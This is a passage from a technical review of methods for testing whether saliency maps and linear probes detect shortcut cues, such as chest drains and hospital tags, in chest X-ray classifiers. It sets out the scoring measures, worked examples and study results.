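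The researchers counted a model as reliant if it scored above 0.85 for any of their three cues. A control model had to score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They trained five models of each kind from different random starting points. The wide gap between the thresholds clearly separates the two groups but excludes moderately reliant models, which may be common in practice.

The control models also help to check whether a pasted tag would disturb any network, even one that doesn't rely on the shortcut. If it would, their predictions would change too.

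The score can miss reliance on a cue in two ways. It counts only changes in the predicted class, so it misses a tag that raises the probability of pre-puberty from 5% to 45% without making it the top choice. It also uses only images that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, so it mainly measures whether the cue is enough on its own to change the prediction. A model that reports pneumothorax only when it detects both a drain and a faint lung edge could score near zero on healthy lungs, even though it relies on the drain.

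Pasting works well for tags and laterality markers, which usually have a plain background. A drain crosses the ribs and the lung, so a convincing edit has to blend it into both.

### Blacking out the lungs

Researchers can also leave the shortcut alone, hide the diseased region and check whether the model still detects the disease. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 PadChest images. They used lung outlines drawn by another network to prepare five versions of every image:

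- the full image;
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline;
- the image with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out;
- only the lungs, with everything else black;
- only the rectangle around the lungs.

They trained separate networks on each version to detect five findings, including pneumothorax, pneumonia and pleural effusion, and tested every network on all five versions.

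The networks did well even when the lungs were masked. When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93 for all five versions. The lowest AUC for pneumonia was 0.74, from networks trained on images with everything inside the rectangle masked. As a baseline, Sourget and colleagues trained a simple model on only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view. Its AUC was 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the masked images must have contained useful information beyond those three facts.

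The networks trained on full images are more relevant to reliance, because they resemble the ones hospitals would use. For all five findings, they did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. The preprint *Mask of truth* (2024) reports their AUCs for effusion as 0.86 without the lungs, 0.47 with only the lungs and 0.91 with only the rectangle.

A radiology resident could not do the same. Sourget and colleagues showed the resident 75 images, three for each combination of finding and masking. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five findings, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible with the lungs masked.

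This is good evidence that the images contain cues outside the lungs that a radiologist would not use. It is weaker evidence about what the full-image networks normally rely on. Those networks saw nothing in training like an X-ray with the lungs blacked out, or one with everything except the lungs blacked out, which may partly explain the AUC of 0.47. The mask's outline also reveals the shape of the lungs, and fluid from an effusion can lie just outside it. Sourget and colleagues say their method evaluates only the risk of shortcut learning. It also can't identify which cue a network used.

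Masking can also miss a shortcut that lies inside the diseased region. In the same study, networks trained to detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye fell to near chance without the optic disc, which doctors examine for this disease. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one of the two groups, healthy or diseased, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC of networks trained on the disc alone to 1.0. These networks were evidently sensitive to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

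### Editing the image with a generative model

A generative model can make changes that would be hard to make by hand, such as removing a pneumothorax while leaving the drain in place. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, did this with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step. They gave it two masks, one marking the pneumothorax to remove and one marking the drain to keep. They needed edited images because their test set had only 16 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax. Editing gave them 628 after they discarded the poor results.

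A classifier trained on data in which drains nearly always accompanied pneumothorax was 93.3% accurate on ordinary test images. On images edited to remove the pneumothorax, it was only 17.9% accurate, because it still reported the disease in 82% of them. The accuracy of a second classifier, which had learned to outline both pneumothoraces and drains, fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%. This suggests that the edits did remove the disease, since otherwise the second classifier should have kept reporting it too.

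This shows only that the first classifier could report a pneumothorax when none was visible. The drain is by far the most likely reason, but everything else outside the edited area also stayed the same. To isolate the drain's effect, researchers have to edit the drain itself. Weng and colleagues designed a method that adds or removes pacemakers in CheXpert images and drains in NIH-CXR14 images while trying to leave the rest of the image unchanged. They measure how much the classifier's confidence changes, so their method can detect partial reliance that the spurious score would miss.

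The weak point of all these methods is the editor. It is trained on hospital images in which drains and pneumothorax occur together, so it can learn the same correlation as the classifier. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an earlier editing method to remove a pneumothorax, it removed the drain as well. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit can make the requested change but also alter another finding or move a support device.

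*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* includes a check for such side effects. After an editor had redrawn X-rays to switch the view, separate classifiers found the new view in 99.6% of the images but the original effusion status in only 73%. Classifier errors may explain some of the difference. Side effects could lower a model's AUC on redrawn images even if the model ignored the view, but they would not explain why the AUC fell further for models whose training data had a stronger link between view and disease.

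### RoentMod and the problem of unrequested findings

Cooke and colleagues checked their editor, RoentMod, more thoroughly than most. RoentMod edits a real X-ray to match a short written request, such as one for a lung mass. A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited images without knowing the requests and judged 93% realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, and Cooke and colleagues dropped them.

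The researchers then tested four publicly available models. They started with MIMIC-CXR images that showed no disease, added one finding at a time, and recorded how the models' estimates for the other findings changed. The models' probabilities were not directly comparable, so the researchers converted each probability to its percentile among that model's predictions across the whole dataset.

Findings that should have been irrelevant changed every model's predictions. ElixrB's predictions changed most for pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), with median rises of 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its estimates for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

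Some of these increases may have been correct. The reviewers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images where the editor was asked for edema, and in 35% to 50% of the images for every other finding. A model that raises its estimate for an enlarged heart after such an edit may have detected one that was visible in the image. Cooke and colleagues removed images with unintended findings only if those findings were outside the eight they were studying, so images with enlarged hearts stayed in. They did compare the models' predictions with how often the reviewers saw each pair of findings together, and the increases are more convincing for pairs that the editor rarely produced together. They also acknowledge that the edits may contain changes too subtle for a human reader to see.

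### Training a matched control model

A control model is most useful when it differs from the reliant model only in the link between the cue and the label in its training data. The comparison model in *RadEdit* is a loose match because it was trained on different images and also learned to draw outlines. It might therefore perform better on edited images for reasons unrelated to drains.

Weng and colleagues came closer by training one model on each of three datasets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained the cue. In the 50% dataset, the cue did not predict the disease. They then gave all the models the same edited images. If the edits affect the models trained on more biased data more strongly, the reason must be something those models learned, because the images are identical.

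Training on a balanced dataset does not guarantee that a control model ignores the shortcut. The model may have started from a network that learned the shortcut from other hospital data, or the cue labels used for balancing may be wrong. The finished model has to be tested in the same way as the reliant one, and the test has to show that it does not rely on the shortcut.

Retraining can also produce a rough control model. Cooke and colleagues trained a new network on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. It largely ignored irrelevant findings, but it now tended to underestimate one finding when another was present. The synthetic images came from RoentMod, the editor they also used for the test, so the network may have partly learned how RoentMod's images look. A test with a different editor would be more convincing.

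### Hit rate and false alarm rate

Once the testers have a set of reliant models and a set of control models, they can run an interpretability tool on all of them. They need a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as reporting the shortcut. For a saliency map, the rule might be that the brightest region overlaps the drain in more than half of the images. Two numbers then describe the tool:

- **Hit rate** = reliant models for which the tool reports the shortcut ÷ all reliant models
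- **False alarm rate** = control models for which the tool reports the shortcut ÷ all control models

Suppose a tester has 200 X-rays without a drain that two models both classify as free of pneumothorax, and adds a drain to each. The first model's prediction changes to pneumothorax on 174 of them, so its spurious score is 174 ÷ 200 = 0.87 and it counts as reliant on the drain. The second model's prediction changes on 12, so its score is 0.06 and it qualifies as a control for this cue.

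The tester repeats this until there are 20 reliant models and 20 control models, then runs the tool on all 40. The tool reports the drain for 17 of the reliant models, a hit rate of 85%, and for 8 of the control models, a false alarm rate of 40%.

Now suppose an auditor uses the tool on 1,000 new models, of which one in ten relies on the drain:

| | Tool reports the drain | Tool does not report it |
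|---|---|---|
| 100 models that rely on the drain | 85 | 15 |
| 900 models that do not | 360 | 540 |

The tool raises 445 alarms, and only 85, or about 19%, are true. An alarm roughly doubles the probability that a model relies on the drain, from 10% to 19%. That may justify examining the model more closely, but not rejecting it. A missing alarm is more informative here, because only 15 of the 555 models without one, or about 3%, rely on the drain. For half of the alarms to be true at the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 40% to about 9%.

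Twenty models of each kind are also too few for precise estimates. With 8 false alarms among 20 control models, the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 61%. Testing each model on more images would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from having so few models. Twenty copies of one network trained from different random starting points would also be weak evidence about other kinds of network.

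Published studies don't always report these two rates. For example, the "false alarm measure" in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* compares explanations of a control model and a reliant model for the same images, all of which contain the cue. For saliency maps, it scores how similar the two maps look. The saliency methods tested had high scores, which is a bad sign, but one can't calculate from these scores what share of an auditor's alarms would be true.

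### When the answer key is wrong

Some of a tool's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five NIH images without pneumothorax that an automatic detector had labeled as having no drain. Three did have one, a small tube near a top corner. Five images are too few to show how common the error is, so anyone using these labels should check a larger sample by hand. If a tool correctly marks a drain that the label omits, the tester will record a false alarm. Unlabeled drains also make comparisons between patients with and without drains less reliable, and they can leave a link between drains and disease in a training set that was supposed to be balanced.

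The disease labels can be wrong too. Rueckel and colleagues point out that a patient with a tube may still have a small pneumothorax that no radiologist can see on the X-ray. If a network reports pneumothorax in such a patient, the tester may attribute the result to the tube even though the network detected the disease.

Shortcuts that occur together are also hard to tell apart. In PadChest, images from one manufacturer's scanners also have an "R" marker in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues trained probes on MedCLIP's activations and could not tell whether the pattern they found came from the scanner, a diffuse cue, or from the marker, a localised one. If the answer key lists only the scanner, a tool that marks the "R" will lose points even if the model uses the marker. Changing one cue at a time would show which one is responsible. Control models may likewise rely on a cue that wasn't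 tested, since passing a test for drains doesn't rule out reliance on heart-monitor wires. In the study with the pasted tag, the control models had passed tests for three cues but could still have relied on a fourth.

Finally, a model may use both the disease and the shortcut. Sourget and colleagues examined a network for enlarged hearts with SHAP, a method that covers up parts of an image and estimates how much each part contributed to the prediction. According to SHAP, the network used the heart and, when there was one, the pacemaker. SHAP is itself an interpretability tool, so this would need to be confirmed by editing the pacemaker. If it is right, a map that highlights only the heart is correct but incomplete, which a yes-or-no answer key can't record. Such a model could easily have a spurious score of 0.4, too high for a control and too low to count as reliant. A test that excludes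 these models will probably overstate how well tools perform, because telling complete dependence from none should be easier than detecting a pacemaker that only sometimes changes the prediction.

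## Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each part of an image by its contribution to a prediction. It is the obvious tool to try on a localised shortcut, because if a model relies on a drain, a correct map should mark the drain. But saliency methods calculate their scores in very different ways, and they can miss a cue for different reasons.

### How a prediction becomes a map

The simplest method measures how quickly the output changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter. If F(x) is the model's score for a disease on the image x, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the input gradient map is:

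Mᵢ = | ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ |

One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training, produces this number for every pixel. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula and those for integrated gradients and Grad-CAM in a benchmark of 13 such methods on general images.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can miss a cue that strongly affects the score. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pasted tag fades into view, and reaches 1 once the tag is half visible. Making the fully visible tag slightly fainter doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the tag is missing from the map, even though removing the tag would lower the score to 0.

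Integrated gradients avoids this problem by measuring the gradient many times. The user picks a baseline image x′, often an all-black one, and fades from it to the real image in small steps. The method averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the change in that pixel's brightness:

Mᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the example, the gradient for the tag is 2 during the first half of the fade and 0 during the second. The average is 1, so the method attributes the whole rise in the score to the tag. The values for all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two images' scores.

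The choice of baseline affects the result. A pixel that is equally bright in the X-ray and the baseline gets a value of zero, even if the model relies on it. A black baseline is therefore awkward for pneumothorax, because air is black on an X-ray. The darkest part of the trapped air would get a value near zero, while a white metal token could get a large one.

Grad-CAM works on the network's last set of feature maps instead of on the pixels. Each feature map Aᵏ is a small grid that records how strongly the network detected one pattern in each part of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight for that pattern, adds up the weighted grids and sets any negative totals to zero:

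αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂F / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

M = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a network that reduces a 320-by-320-pixel X-ray to a 10-by-10 grid, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray, which makes it look smoother but adds no detail. A chest drain is much narrower than a block. Grad-CAM can mark the area around a drain, but it can't separate the drain from a lung edge in the same block, and a radiologist would look at the lung edge.

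Chapagai and colleagues also point out that in networks like theirs, which average each feature map and then apply one linear layer, the saliency map's values add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. This holds before negative values are set to zero. The map only spreads the score over the image, so it isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

SHAP, which hides parts of the image, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. The players here are regions of the image, and the payout v(S) is the model's output when only the regions in the set S are visible. Region i gets:

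φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out region i, and n is the number of regions. SHAP reveals the regions one at a time, records how much the output changes when region i appears, and averages that change over every possible order.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.3 with only the heart visible, 0.8 with only a tag visible and 0.9 with both. The tag adds 0.7 if it appears first and 0.6 if it appears second, so its value is the average, 0.65. The heart adds 0.2 if it appears first and 0.1 if it appears second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

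With 50 regions there are about a quadrillion sets to try, so software estimates the values from a sample of them and groups pixels into blocks called superpixels. If a block contains both a thin cue and ordinary tissue, they get the same value.

### Six methods against planted cues

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested how well such maps show a planted shortcut. They trained classifiers on CheXpert to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and planted one of three cues in the positive images:

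- a hospital tag in the lower left corner;
- bright vertical lines, like those that foreign material in the path of the X-ray beam can cause;
- a slanting occlusion that hid part of the lower image.

The cue was added to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and to none of the negative ones. The test images had the same share of cues, so an ordinary test could not expose the shortcut. The classifiers' AUC rose with the share of cues and was almost 1 at 100%.

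Five of the methods were used to explain a standard network, ResNet50. Two of these were Grad-CAM and SHAP. The third, Guided Backpropagation, is a variant of the input gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. The fourth, LIME, hides random combinations of superpixels and fits a simple linear model to the results. The fifth, Gifsplanation, alters the image to change the prediction and shows what it altered. The sixth method, Attri-Net, is itself a classifier. It generates a map for each disease and then makes its prediction from that map with a simple formula.

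Sun and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. The first, confounder sensitivity, measures how much of the cue the map marks:

**Confounder sensitivity = cue pixels among the top 10% of the map's pixels ÷ all cue pixels**

If a tag covers 1,000 pixels and 700 of them have values in the top tenth of the map's values, the score is 0.7. A map of random numbers would score about 0.1. The measure does not penalize a map for marking other parts of the image, which is sensible because the model may be using those too.

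The second measure compares the map of an image with the cue to the map of the same image without it, using normalised cross-correlation. In its usual form, for two maps a and b with N pixels each, this is:

**NCC = (1/N) × Σᵢ (aᵢ − mean of a)(bᵢ − mean of b) ÷ (spread of a × spread of b)**

The spread is the standard deviation. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A good method should have a low score when the model relies on the cue, because removing the cue should change the map, and a high score when the model ignores it.

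Both measures used up to 100 images per test, and only images on which the prediction flipped when the cue was added or removed. This is a strength because it establishes reliance on the cue for each image scored. It also left some gaps in the results at 100%, where no image met the condition.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to size, because a superpixel can easily cover a small tag completely. A chest drain is long and thin, so the result for the lines is probably a better guide to how SHAP would do on a drain. Attri-Net had the most balanced results and was the only method that showed the lines in an easily understood form. But it can't explain a model someone else has already trained, which is what an auditor usually has.

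The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity scores whether or not the training data contained the cue. Someone who saw only its maps for models that relied on the cue might have thought it had found the shortcut.

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation to a COVID-19 classifier, using real hospital images. Grad-CAM mostly marked the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. The finer guided backpropagation maps also marked heart-monitor wires, tubes and written annotations, which Harkness and colleagues describe as possible shortcuts. They may well be shortcuts, but the maps can't confirm it, because the method can mark a cue just as strongly in a model that never learned it.

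At 0%, a sensitivity above 0 isn't necessarily a false alarm, because an image counted only if the cue flipped the model's prediction. An occlusion might do that by hiding part of the heart, and a map that marked the occlusion would then be right. Sun and colleagues say that an ideal method would have a sensitivity of 0 there, because the model had no shortcut to learn, but a fair measure of false alarms would use images on which the cue made no difference. The study also scored pixels rather than verdicts on whole models, so its results can't be converted into a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

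Both measures need information that an auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't have. Confounder sensitivity requires knowing exactly which pixels belong to the cue, and the correlation requires a copy of each image without the cue. They show whether a map reveals the cue to someone who already knows where to look for it.

### Agreement with a radiologist's outline

When there is no known cue, researchers often compare a saliency map with a radiologist's outline of the disease. CheXlocalize, a public set of such outlines for CheXpert images, covers ten findings. A common score is the share of images in which the map's brightest point falls inside the outline. Researchers usually call this the hit rate, but "pointing rate" avoids confusion with the share of shortcut-reliant models that a tool detects.

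On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, Chapagai and colleagues measured a pointing rate of 57.5% for Grad-CAM on their convolutional network, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked the same findings. In the original CheXlocalize benchmark, all seven saliency methods tested located findings less well than radiologists did. The benchmark's result for support devices is the most relevant to drains. The classifier detected devices with an AUC of 0.97, but the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map was on the device in only about 36% of images. A model could hardly detect devices that well without using them, so Grad-CAM could easily miss a drain that a model relies on.

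For diseases, a low pointing rate can mean either that the map is wrong or that it correctly shows the model using something other than the disease. If a pneumothorax classifier relied on the chest drain, a map that correctly marked the drain would fail this test, while a map that always marked the edge of the lung, whatever the model used, would do better.

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed how far the score can move when the saliency method stays the same. They trained a network on CheXpert and then continued the training with an extra penalty:

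**Total loss = classification error + average squared difference between the map and the outline**

One copy of the network was trained to produce Grad-CAM maps that matched the radiologists' outlines, and another was trained with the outlines inverted, so that its maps would highlight areas outside the disease. The experiment covered atelectasis and enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest.

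| Network | Atelectasis: AUC | Atelectasis: pointing rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: pointing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained toward the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained away from the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Every test used Grad-CAM, so the choice of method can't explain the differences. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such tests mainly evaluate the model, or at best the model and the method together.

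A more worrying possibility is that the extra training moved the maps without changing which parts of the X-ray the networks relied on. Each cell of Grad-CAM's grid draws on a wide area of the image, so a network can store evidence about the lung in a cell far from it. One would have to edit the images to find out whether this happened. If it did, a developer could train a model to produce reassuring maps while it still used a shortcut, and its AUC would not reveal this.

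Chapagai and colleagues tested whether predictions with plausible saliency maps are more likely to be right. They scored each map by dividing the share of its total saliency that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest takes up, so an even map scores 1. On images from the NIH, the source of the network's training data, this score did not separate correct positive calls from false alarms (AUC 0.48). The network's confidence separated them better (AUC 0.65). On images from two hospitals in Vietnam, the AUC was 0.62 for the map score and 0.69 for confidence.

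The maps for false alarms were typically just as concentrated on the chest as those for correct calls. Checking whether a map stays on the anatomy might expose a model that relies on a token in the corner of the image, but it is a poor test for reliance on a drain, which is inside the chest.

### Moving the map onto the anatomy

If saliency maps show what a model relies on, then training a model to keep its maps on the right anatomy should make it work better where the shortcut fails. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected this but found little support for it in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

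Two tasks used real X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect cardiomegaly in a mixture of PadChest and NIH images. 90% of the positive training images came from PadChest, and the test set reversed this correlation. In the second, the network had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images shared one view, either front to back or back to front. The test set reversed this correlation too. A network that relies on either shortcut will rank many test patients without the disease above patients with it, so its AUC can fall below 0.5.

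They then compared ordinary training with five ways of steering a network toward a chosen region. For cardiomegaly this region was a circle that left out the edges of the image, and for pneumonia it was the boxes that experts had drawn around the disease:

- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalize input gradients outside the region;
- ActDiff compares the network's internal response to the full image with its response to a copy in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled, and penalizes any difference;
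- the adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two responses apart, and trains the classifier to prevent it from succeeding;
- masked training uses only the shuffled copies.

They scored each map by selecting its brightest pixels, as many as the region contained, and dividing the overlap between those pixels and the region by their combined area. The table gives the average scores over ten networks for maps from integrated gradients.

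| Training | Site task: AUC | Site task: overlap | View task: AUC | View task: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, on data without the shortcut | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

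In the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its maps moved further from the disease. GradMask produced some of the best maps, but its networks did no better than guessing. In the site task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUC. But choosing networks by their maps would have favored the ActDiff networks over those trained without any shortcut (map scores of 0.58 against 0.42), even though the ActDiff networks had a much lower AUC (0.73 against 0.93).

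Viviano and colleagues also ran the experiment on toy images, in which a network had to count crosses and a small box in one corner revealed the answer. On these images, better saliency maps did accompany better results, perhaps because the box had a fixed position outside the region of interest.

These results don't prove that the maps were wrong. A network trained to ignore the edges of an image can still find traces of the hospital or the view inside the chosen region, and a map that marks the region would then be correct. Even without a shortcut, the pneumonia maps overlapped so little with the boxes that a relationship would have been hard to detect. Viviano and colleagues add that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and testing were large. The study does undermine the assumption that a model will work elsewhere if its map covers the heart or lungs.

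### Cues that cover the whole image

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the root cause of such failures "may not always be spatially defined". A simple case shows what this does to a map. Imagine a classifier that has learned to recognize a hospital by its brighter images, so that its score is just the average brightness times a constant w. With N pixels, that is:

F(x) = (w/N) × Σᵢ xᵢ

The input gradient is w/N for every pixel, so the map is uniform. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel (w/N) × xᵢ, which is a copy of the X-ray, with the bones and heart brightest because they are white. Both maps are mathematically correct, but neither indicates that the model relies on overall brightness. The second could persuade a doctor that the model was using the heart.

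Confounder sensitivity also fails when the cue covers the whole image. The top 10% of the map is then always inside the cue, so the score is 0.1 whether or not the model relies on the cue. Comparing the maps of an image with and without the cue could still reveal a change, but not what the model had picked up.

Hiding regions one at a time has a different problem, because it can miss evidence that is present in many regions. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify hospitals, and most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough for it to do so. When one of those regions is hidden, the network can still identify the hospital from the rest, so its output may barely change. Every region then looks unimportant, although together they determine the result. SHAP is less vulnerable because it also tries hiding many regions at once, but it would give each region only a small share of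 the credit.

A saliency map of a diffuse cue often marks a place where the cue is visible. In the COVID-19 data that Harkness and colleagues used, the view was linked to the disease, with 83% of the positive training images taken from front to back, compared with 65% of the negative ones. Their maps consistently marked the borders of the heart, whose appearance depends heavily on the view. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the classifier used the view as a shortcut, but someone who didn't already suspect the view would have seen only that the maps marked the heart.

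The error counts are more convincing. The classifier gave more false positives on front-to-back images, and a version trained on images cropped to the lungs gave even more. Cropping removes a token in the corner but not a difference that also runs through the lungs.

### Maps of transformer models

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, but many newer X-ray models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and passes information between them. Components called attention heads give each patch a weight for how much information to take from each of the others. These weights look like a ready-made saliency map. Attention rollout combines them across layers:

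R_L = ½ (A_L + I) R_(L−1)

A_L holds the average attention weights in layer L. The identity matrix, I, represents the information that each patch carries forward unchanged, and R₀ = I. The final map shows how much of each patch's information could have reached the part of the network that makes the prediction, but not whether the prediction depends on that information.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found that an attention head in a common vision transformer often fixed on text in the top left corner of chest X-rays. In 123 of 200 images, it gave the corner more than twice as much weight as the center. When they painted over the text, the head moved some of its attention to the lungs, so it was responding to the text. They also switched off the same head in a transformer trained for X-ray diagnosis. This changed 4.9% of the predictions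 for images in which the head had fixed on the corner and 5.2% of the predictions for the others. Also switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other parts of the network carry the same information, so the shortcut survives and tests of the output can't detect it. A simpler explanation is that the predictions never depended on the text. The attention head was already present in a model trained only on everyday photographs, from which it can't have learned any link between hospital text and disease. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test this directly, but Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured only the effect on attention.

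Methods that work on convolutional networks may not work on transformers. Chapagai and colleagues trained one model of each type on the same NIH images. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were nearly uniform, and its pointing rate on CheXlocalize was 38%, compared with 57.5% for the convolutional network. On the NIH images, the brightest point in the transformer's maps never fell on a pneumothorax. SHAP and LIME agreed moderately well with each other on the transformer, but hardly at all with Grad-CAM.

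Nishankar and colleagues also found, using general images, that the ranking of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Attention rollout was stable but located objects poorly. SHAP did well in the study by Sun and colleagues, but they tested it on a convolutional network, so someone would have to repeat the test on a transformer before relying on SHAP for one.

Saliency maps appear to do even worse on vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered each small patch of an X-ray in turn, measured how much the model's answer shifted, and compared the resulting map with the model's attention. In three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, the correlation was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17, so the patches with the most attention tended to matter slightly less.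 On a second dataset it was slightly positive, at about 0.05 or 0.06. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image, so it relied too little on the image for a map to explain much.

The study also ran two convolutional networks as controls and reports that both passed the tests against radiologists' outlines. Their contrast with the vision-language models is weaker than this suggests, because one control placed 21% of its map inside the outlines, about the same as the best vision-language model. The comparison with covered patches is stronger evidence against attention maps because it doesn't depend on where a radiologist would look.

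Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, came closer to establishing ground truth. They asked six vision-language models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding and kept only the correct answers. They then used the RadEdit image editor to test each case, keeping those in which the answer changed when they erased the finding from the region experts had marked, but stayed the same when they edited the rest of the image. In the remaining 3,940 cases, the marked region evidently drove the answer, so any good saliency map should have highlighted it.

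None of the 11 existing methods reliably located the correct region. On one of the three datasets, a method that weights attention by gradients had the highest overlap, at 39%. Its boxes contained 99.9% of the correct region, but only 39% of the area inside them was correct, so it had evidently marked nearly the whole image. On a dataset with smaller findings, the same method's overlap was below 8%, and the best existing method reached only 14%.

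Xiong and colleagues then built MedFocus, which covers one named part of the anatomy at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. It raised the overlap to 54% on the first dataset but only to 15% on the one with smaller findings. Its list of 11 parts, such as the heart and the two lungs, does not include a drain, so someone would have to suspect the drain first and add it to the list.

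The filter also removed the cases that matter most for finding shortcuts, because it kept an answer only if the model had relied on the disease. Researchers could use the same procedure to build a test for shortcuts by erasing the drain instead of the disease and keeping the cases in which the answer flipped.

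## Linear probes and concept vectors

Saliency maps highlight regions of an image, so they are little help with cues that fill the whole X-ray, such as scanner noise or brightness. Linear probes and concept vectors avoid this limit because they work on a network's activations instead of the image. But the information they find in the activations may not affect the prediction.

### Training a linear probe

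To find out whether a pneumothorax classifier encodes drains, a researcher needs a set of X-rays with drain labels. The researcher runs each X-ray through the classifier and records the activations at one layer, a list of numbers a₁ to aₘ. In DenseNet-121, a convolutional network common in X-ray research, the last layer before the output has 1,024 of them. The probe turns these numbers into a probability that the image shows a drain:

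p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The classifier stays frozen, so it can't learn anything about drains during this training. The researcher then measures the probe's AUC on new patients.

Probes are deliberately simple because a large network trained on the activations might learn to detect a drain itself, much as it could from the pixels. A linear probe succeeds only if the layer already encodes the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The classifier's output is usually a weighted sum of the last layer too, so it could use any information that a probe can extract from that layer.

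Whether it does depends on the weights. Suppose the last layer has only two activations. A pneumothorax raises both by 1, while a drain raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The classifier adds the two activations to get its disease score, and the drain probe subtracts the second from the first:

| Image | First activation | Second activation | Disease score (sum) | Drain probe (difference) |
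|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no drain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy, drain | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The probe detects every drain, but adding a drain never changes the disease score, so the network encodes drains without relying on them for that score.

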